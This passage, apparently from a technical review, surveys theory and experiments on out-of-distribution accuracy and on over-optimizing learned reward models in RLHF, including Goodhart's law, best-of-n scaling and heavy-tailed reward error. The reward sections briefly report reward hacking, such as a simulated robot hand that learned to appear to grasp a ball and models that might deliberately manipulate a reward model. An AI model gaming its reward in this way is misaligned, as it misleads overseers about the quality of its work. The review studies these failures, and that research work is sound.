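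target error ≤ source error + ½·d + λ

Two classifiers of the type being trained may disagree with each other at different rates on source examples and on target examples. The distance d is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all possible pairs of such classifiers. Measuring d requires no labels.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the classifier for which that sum is smallest. If λ is large, no classifier of this type does well on both distributions.

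The proof compares the trained classifier with the best joint predictor. On a target example, the trained classifier can be wrong only if the joint predictor is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Suppose a classifier of product reviews has a source error of 5%, and the best joint predictor is wrong on 1% of source reviews and 3% of target reviews, so λ is 0.04. To estimate d, Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. If it is right 70% of the time on each, ½·d is at least 0.40. The bound on the target error is then no lower than

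0.05 + 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.49

If the second classifier could tell familiar data from unfamiliar data 75% of the time, the bound on error would be at least 0.50, which is no better than flipping a coin, however accurate the first classifier was. Reviews of books and of clothes are easy to tell apart, yet a classifier that has learned what "excellent" means should still do fairly well on both.

In their experiment, Ben-David and colleagues used clothing reviews as the target. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance term alone was well above one half. The correction for finite samples, given their 1,600-word vocabulary and about 6,000 unlabeled reviews of each kind, comes to about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews of each kind. They didn't expect meaningful numbers from so little data, but they showed that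 more distant sources led to higher errors, which matches the shape of the bound.

A deeper difficulty is that λ depends on target labels, and a developer who had enough of them to estimate λ accurately could train on them instead. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same kinds of terms in later bounds, and estimating the one that corresponds to λ usually still requires some labeled target data. Ignoring λ is risky. One popular technique shrinks d by training a network to represent source and target examples so that they are hard to tell apart, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that features learned this way can have a much higher λ than those of an ordinary pretrained network.

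### Accuracy on the line

Even a tight bound would only limit how far target error can be from source error, without showing where in that range a model falls. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line, so a model's in-distribution accuracy closely predicted its out-of-distribution accuracy.

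The line appears after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. A line through zero with slope 0.7 would predict that a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data has 76% on unfamiliar data, and that one with 97.7% has 92%.

R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

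| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten categories) | New photos collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos from another collection, CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | New photos collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
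| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing model size, training length or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data, but not off it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) supports this rule with a newer test of image classifiers. Larger models in one family lost less accuracy on altered images, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for their higher accuracy on familiar data.

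Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumors. Its unfamiliar images come from a hospital outside the training set. Models that were right 95% of the time on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. The line also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 photos with random noise added and for one way of splitting the wildlife photos.

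Pretraining on other data had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, but those trained further on the wildlife photos followed a different one. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy going from its old test photos to its new ones than the usual line predicts.

### Why there might be a line

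Miller and colleagues showed how a line can arise in a simple case. Each example is a list of n numbers, and the two classes form round clouds centered at μ and −μ with spread σ. A classifier with weights θ divides the space with a flat boundary. Its probit accuracy is the distance from a cloud's center to the boundary, divided by σ.

Now shift the data. Multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and push the centers a distance β along a random direction Δ. Then

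probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ)·probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

where ID means in-distribution. The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second varies between classifiers, but it is tiny when n is large, because two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 100,000 dimensions, (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖ is typically about 0.003.

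This explanation also predicts that the line should fail in some cases, for example when a shift changes the shape of the clouds. Random noise of equal strength in every direction does this to photographs, which vary much more in some directions than in others. With such noise on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the explanation because changing the suspected cause changed the effect. But real images do not form two round clouds, and nobody can yet use this theory to tell from a new hospital's scans whether the line will hold.

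### How memorized errors reverse the line

The second term is small only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the two are related, and models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

Their explanation starts with wrong labels in the training data. The real signal points to the right label, so a model that fits a mislabeled example perfectly has to use something else, such as irrelevant details that happen to single out that example. Each detail gets a small weight, so it does little harm on familiar data. But if a shift in the data pushes many of these details in the wrong direction together, their small effects add up.

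Sanyal and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a positive example a score of at most 2 and will label it negative if the score drops below zero. The classifier weights each of k irrelevant features by 0.1, and the shift lowers each of these features by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For k = 50, the shift lowers the score by 2.5 on average, and the theorem guarantees at least a 22% chance of an error. For k = 100, the shift lowers the score by 5 on average, and the chance of an error is at least 98.9%.

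When some labels are wrong, adding data can raise in-distribution accuracy while lowering out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize. This happened in a simulation with label noise.

The experiments on images also involved a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which then labels any animal on grass a cow. Sanyal and colleagues used satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the label, mislabeled some of them at a noise rate of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher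 in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive without label noise. It was also positive, but weaker, when the labels were noisy and the networks had not fitted them all.

So a spurious feature alone was not enough to reverse the correlation; the networks also had to memorize wrong labels. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and on a second dataset, of colored handwritten digits, the correlation stayed positive at low noise rates. Where the reversal does happen, it is a real limit, because the shift is related to what the models learned and better measurement would not change that.

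### Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that reversals also happen without added noise, and that researchers have missed them because of how they choose models. Researchers usually train each model for a fixed time or keep the version with the best in-distribution accuracy. Consider two training runs with these invented results:

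| Run | Stage | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 92% | 85% |
| A | Late | 95% | 78% |
| B | Early | 90% | 80% |
| B | Late | 93% | 73% |

Within each run, accuracy on unfamiliar data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. Someone who keeps only the version of each run that is most accurate on familiar data will discard the early version of A, which is the best model for unfamiliar data. They will compare only the two late versions, and of those, the one that is more accurate on familiar data is also more accurate on unfamiliar data.

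Teney and colleagues found something like this on Camelyon17. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds for one to ten passes over the data. Within most of the ten groups, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The pattern became obvious when they added 24,000 models trained with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the inverse pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had found such a band in a large 2022 study and reported no inverse correlations on any dataset. Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets with ordinary training methods and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four.

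But selection can't explain every line. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass over the CIFAR-10 training data, including early versions that a developer would discard, and R² was still 0.99. They had already reported Camelyon17 as an exception. For mild shifts such as newly collected photos, the line is probably real. Teney and colleagues likewise expect inverse patterns mainly under larger shifts, and say it is difficult to estimate how common they are.

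The trade-off may not be inevitable on Camelyon17 either. Teney and colleagues note that methods with built-in knowledge of the task beat their best models on data from both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Their result applies to models found by standard training, and a better training method could give a different result.

The choice of selection rule still affects which training methods look best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods designed for unfamiliar data with ordinary training on seven collections of datasets, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of those methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. Teney and colleagues agree that a rule is needed but object to using in-distribution accuracy, because that excludes any method that sacrifices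 a little of it for better results on other data. Selecting by OOD accuracy instead would require labeled examples from the target, which a developer would also need to estimate λ.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on some groups of examples in an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set and worse on others. To find groups where they do worse, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to select a subset on which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy.

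Chest X-rays had the largest subset with a negative correlation, as a share of the test set. Across all 71,433 X-rays from an unfamiliar source, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86, but on a selected subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. Both can be true if the remaining X-rays have a strong enough positive trend. For instance, if a model with higher in-distribution accuracy loses 2 points on 77% of the X-rays and gains 20 points on the other 23%, its overall OOD accuracy rises by about 3 points. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a set of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photos, and 6% of a set of sketches.

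An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that weren't used to select it. The correlation was still negative, though weaker when the new models had entirely different architectures. Randomly chosen subsets still had a positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

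It is less clear who would be affected. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared only slightly more often in the selected X-rays (68%) than in all of them (61%). Salaudeen and colleagues also used AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were unreliable. A hospital therefore can't easily tell whether its patients resemble those in the subset. Someone who cares only about average accuracy could reasonably hold the opposing view that a feature isn't spurious if it helps on average across unfamiliar data, but a model that is better on average can still be worse for some patients.

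Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and treat the line as a sign that the test may be flawed. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the popular datasets they examined still show the line, so they conclude that these datasets don't test for spurious features. This is a good argument against using such datasets to certify robustness. But if we replaced them with datasets chosen because the line fails, we still wouldn't learn how often it fails in practice. Results also vary between tests designed around spurious features. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one could do badly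 on another.

### Language models

Language models have a similar regularity, but for loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, whose work supports the correspondence between loss and capability, compared losses on different texts and tests across more than 6,000 saved models. The losses on two datasets, x and y, were related by

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted. Even Llama and Mamba, two very different architectures, followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same text, but changing the text moved the models to a different curve.

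This evidence is weaker than that from the image experiments, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared general web text with downstream tests rather than using matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets.

Better language models tend to score higher on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so two out-of-distribution (OOD) tests may appear to measure the same robustness when both just reflect overall quality. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore predicts each OOD score from the in-distribution score and compares only the differences between the actual and predicted scores.

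The size of the drop also depends on the kind of change. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Accuracy was 98% on familiar prompts, 83% when the prompts were in another language, and 71% when they were reworded. On the MMLU exam questions, new symbols for the answer options lowered accuracy from 65% to 60%, and an added distraction lowered it to 55%. A single score on familiar data can't predict both results for a task without information about the change.

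Small controlled experiments show that models with equal scores on familiar data can perform differently on unfamiliar data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models learned rules from sequences of tokens. In some training sets, each token always played the same role, so a model could memorize roles instead of learning the rule. The test reversed the roles. Models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a larger vocabulary succeeded. The more varied data had apparently made learning the rule easier than memorizing so many roles.

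*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reads all its previous reasoning with one that solves each subtask separately, seeing only that subtask's text. On familiar data, the theoretical guarantees for the two differ only by a constant factor. On unfamiliar data, the first model can fail because it may have learned to use clues from outside the subtask, and those clues change. It could have represented the correct rule, but training favored the simpler shortcut. Good behavior learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations.

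### When nobody knows what is unfamiliar

All these results require knowing which data are in-distribution. That is easy for a classifier trained on data from four hospitals. It is harder for a model trained on much of the public web, which includes photographs taken in fog, medical scans, sketches and text in many languages. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, an outside tester can't check whether an example is unfamiliar, or even whether the model was trained on the test itself.

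The problem can persist even with more data. Teney and colleagues point out that if cows usually appear on grass, they will still be mostly on grass in a larger sample of the same web. A cow on a beach is then inside the training distribution but very rare, so the model may still get it wrong.

Contamination, the presence of test examples in the training data, can make a model look robust when it isn't. Suppose a model scores 80% on familiar questions and would score 60% on new ones of an unfamiliar kind. If 40% of the supposedly unfamiliar questions were in its training data with their answers, and it remembers them all, it will score 76%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, although the model is no better at questions it hasn't seen.

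Less obviously, training data can make a test familiar without containing any of its questions. A model trained on many foggy photographs may really be good at recognizing objects in fog, which is useful, but foggy photographs are no longer unfamiliar data for it. Its score on them doesn't indicate how well it will perform on distortions absent from its training data.

Both possibilities affect the results for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), these models took 14 of the top 15 places for out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy among image classifiers. The best of them scored 0.87, while the best model trained on a large set of images alone scored 0.79. The study attributes the lead partly to learning from language, since the other models also had large training sets. But the size of a training set reveals little about its contents,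 so the lead could also come from the particular images the vision-language models were trained on.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the subsets where ordinary classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data had tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. For the vision-language models, the two accuracies were positively correlated on every image dataset with reported results, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either the "familiar" or the "unfamiliar" images, so both may have been out of distribution for them. Many of the datasets are also public, so the models may have trained on both.

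One remedy is to invent new distortions. Models had reached near-perfect scores on older tests of distorted images, but it was unclear whether they had become robust or had been trained on the same distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) responded with six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. These were difficult for leading models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models still matched or beat the best human observers, so exposure to the old distortions can't fully explain their progress. A public test like this loses its value once its images, or similar ones, enter training data.

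Another approach is to look for natural images that models handle badly. *OODBench* (2026) sorted images by existing models' scores, and every vision-language model it tested did significantly worse on the resulting OOD-H set than on in-distribution images. Some of this drop may not come from unfamiliarity, because sorting by model scores may also pick out images that are hard for other reasons, such as a small or hidden object.

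Robustness to one kind of change may also not extend to another. Some developers have retrained CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, to resist images altered by an attacker. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) audited these retrained versions on natural variations instead, and they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

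## Optimizing a learned reward too hard

In the accuracy studies, the unfamiliar data came from outside, such as from a new hospital or a fog filter. Developers can also produce unfamiliar data themselves by training a language model to get high scores from a second model that has learned to score answers. As training changes the language model's answers, the second model scores answers that are less and less like the ones it learned from.

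### Rewards learned from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r. Under the usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

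A difference of 1 means people choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The learned reward is a proxy for a true or "gold" reward, and the two can diverge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces the general idea to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Citation counts, one of the paper's examples, give some information about a scientist's work until scientists start writing papers to collect citations. Developers can't use the adage to work out how much optimization is too much, so researchers have tried to replace it with a formula.

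### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

A formula needs a measure of how hard someone has optimized. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the trained model P and the starting model Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers x and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37. A model that always gives an answer that used to have a probability of one in a thousand has moved by log 1,000, or 6.9. The order matters: in the first example, KL(Q‖P) is 0.51.

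The simplest way to optimize a reward leaves the model's parameters alone. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If ties are rare, the KL divergence from the starting model is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the highest-reward answer from ten samples gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the original model, and choosing from a thousand gives 5.9. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's parameters, and developers often subtract a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

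### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as the proxy reward rises. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

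The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, which is called over-optimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it.

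For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The peak gain is therefore α²/(4β), and the whole gain has disappeared by d = α/β, twice as far out. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
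| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Sampling far more answers than that reduces the gain only slightly at first, because each further step in d takes many more answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d.

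Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000. Few scaling laws in this field have passed such a test, although the extrapolation was smaller than it sounds, because raising n 60-fold increases d by only 30%. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the full range of data, so it had no comparable test. It also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

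The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

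KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain, partly because a model can change in many ways that have nothing to do with reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early, because it didn't change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

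Both formulas predict that gold reward will fall without limit under much stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues also expect their laws to break down if a language model can deliberately manipulate the reward model. The GPT-3 models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, so the experiment provides little evidence about how current models would behave.

One remedy is to collect fresh labels during training and replace the reward model several times. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, replacing it k times over a total distance d adds βd·log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their formula but did not test it. The prediction must fail for large k, because each stage would then be too short for the formula to apply.

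### What a gold model leaves out

These experiments measure how badly a small network copies a larger one, the gold model. A human judge differs from a gold model in ways that could move the peak or change the shape of the curve.

People's choices are themselves a proxy for what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model can't reveal this kind of error, since its score is correct by definition. The problem probably gets worse when the answers are too hard for the judges to check, as happens when supervisors are weaker than the model they train.

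The gold model and its proxies in the 2022 experiment also all had the GPT-3 design, so they may have shared blind spots that a person would not have. An answer that exploited a shared blind spot would raise both scores and count as an improvement.

A gold reward can be far from a sensible judgment. In one example, a language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a small proxy scored its answers. The proxy's best of ten was a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. Its best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and its best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model thus scored the pothole above the sponge, though most people who know the riddle would disagree.

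The fall in gold reward is still good evidence about proxies. A developer who relied on one of these reward models far from its training data would have made the language model worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to learn. Better measurement would not change that. The values of α and β are specific to this setup, and the formulas may be too.

### Error unrelated to quality

To see why the gold reward falls, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The simplest case is an error that has nothing to do with V. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with proxy reward u has an expected true reward of

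u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, because half of the apparent gain is luck. This is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean. It makes results disappointing, but a higher score still means a higher expected true reward, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the decline. They mainly suspect that the proxy's rules stop working far from its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might learn to prefer length and then reward answers that are far too long.

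Independent error is even more harmless under ideal training with a KL penalty. The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(U/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting. Since

e^(U/λ) = e^(V/λ) · e^(X/λ)

and X is unrelated to V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and cancels in the rescaling. The true reward ends up distributed exactly as if the reward model had been perfect, and lowering λ always raises its average. The error still wastes some of the KL budget. With normal distributions of equal variance, the true gain at a given KL divergence is 71% of what a perfect reward model would bring.

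The cancellation requires e^(X/λ) to have a finite average, so very large errors must be very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight λ goes to zero.

Under best-of-n sampling, unlike exact tilting, independent, bounded error can make the true reward fall for a while as n grows. Suppose the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the learned reward mistakenly adds 10 to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. The answer chosen from 100 has an average true reward of about 2.3, because the sample usually contains no answer with the bonus. With 1,000 answers the average is only 1.4, because an answer with the bonus usually wins. With 100,000 it is back to 2.5, because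 the winner is the best of about 100 answers with the bonus.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Financial returns are an example. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

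The proof builds such a model. Leave the starting model almost unchanged, but raise the probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t. Since each of these answers is worth more than t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

where P(X > t) is how often the starting model gives such an answer. For c = 10, the table compares a heavy tail, P(X > t) = t^(−3), with an exponential one, P(X > t) = e^(−t).

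| Threshold t | Share of extreme answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, rarer and more extreme answers produce the same gain with almost no KL divergence, while the exponential tail always requires a KL divergence of about 10 for that gain.

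If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, these models have a huge proxy reward but a true reward no better than the starting model's, since almost all their answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, because the benefit of training disappears but the model doesn't become worse. A similar theorem holds for selecting answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold. When the sum of a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed number is very large, the heavy-tailed number is nearly always the cause. Here that number is the error, so a very high proxy reward is no evidence of quality.

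The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely drive up both the reward and the KL divergence, and that a bounded reward would prevent the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers. In the first row of the table, the extreme answers become ten million times as likely. Best-of-n can't do this because it makes an answer at most n times as likely.

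Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The reward distributions looked roughly normal except for Starling on random sequences, where the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Outputting that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for so large a divergence.

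The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and other reward models may differ.

### Error related to quality

If a reward model's error had light tails and were independent of quality, optimization could not cause a lasting decline in quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are related, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes tend to be bad in other ways. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than public ones. For best-of-n, the decline could also be temporary, since the example of rare, mistaken bonuses shows that quality can fall for a while even when error is independent.

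Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out two cases in which the error depends on the goal. In the first, both are normal. If the goal has variance a, the error variance b, and their covariance is c, then selecting answers with a proxy reward above a high threshold m gives an average goal of about

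m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This always rises with m if the goal varies more than the error, but otherwise it may not. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse answer even though nothing is heavy-tailed. Because the fraction doesn't change with m, this kind of dependence can't produce a rise followed by a fall. That happens only if the relation between score and quality changes as optimization proceeds, as it would if the proxy had learned a rule like "longer is better".

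In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors coincide with low values of the goal. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. When error and goal are linked, the outcome depends on that link as well as on the tail.

### The square-root law and the exact formula

When d is small, the best-of-n formula is close to αd, so the gain grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether this square-root growth is a law.

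Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward, assuming that the true rewards of answers are normal with standard deviation σ and independent of each other:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K comes from an inequality that holds for every positive t,

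gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, make no assumption about how rewards are distributed. Their formula applies to the tilted model P, the best possible one for a penalty λ, and it can be derived in a few lines. By the definition of tilting,

log(P(x)/Q(x)) = r(x)/λ − log Z

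where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging both sides over the answers of P gives KL(P‖Q) on the left. Averaging over the answers of Q gives −KL(Q‖P). Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z and leaves

gain = λ·[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that this "disproves" the square-root scaling people had believed in, though they accept the square root as an upper bound for rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

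For a normal reward, the two results agree exactly. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ moves its mean by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. Each of the two KL divergences is then σ²/(2λ²), so the exact formula gives

gain = λ·σ²/λ² = σ²/λ

Since K = σ²/(2λ²), this is the same as σ√(2K). For example, if σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, then K is 2 and both formulas give a gain of 2.

The results differ when the reward has a different distribution. The next table shows the gains from exact tilting for a normally distributed reward, an exponentially distributed one, and one that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the last case, the starting model is right 10% of the time. Gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the starting model.

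| KL budget | Normal | Exponential | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 3.0 |

Quadrupling the budget doubles the gain only in the normal column. The exponentially distributed reward eventually grows almost in proportion to the budget, while the right-or-wrong reward stops growing at a KL divergence of 2.3, when every answer is correct. The square-root law therefore describes normally distributed rewards. Since the formula reproduces the law in that case, "disproves" is too strong.

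Best-of-n depends on the distribution in the same way. Zhang and colleagues bound the highest of n rewards by a multiple of (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 doubles log n, which multiplies the bound by 1.4 for normal tails (θ = 2), by 2 for exponential tails (θ = 1), and by 4 if θ is 0.5.

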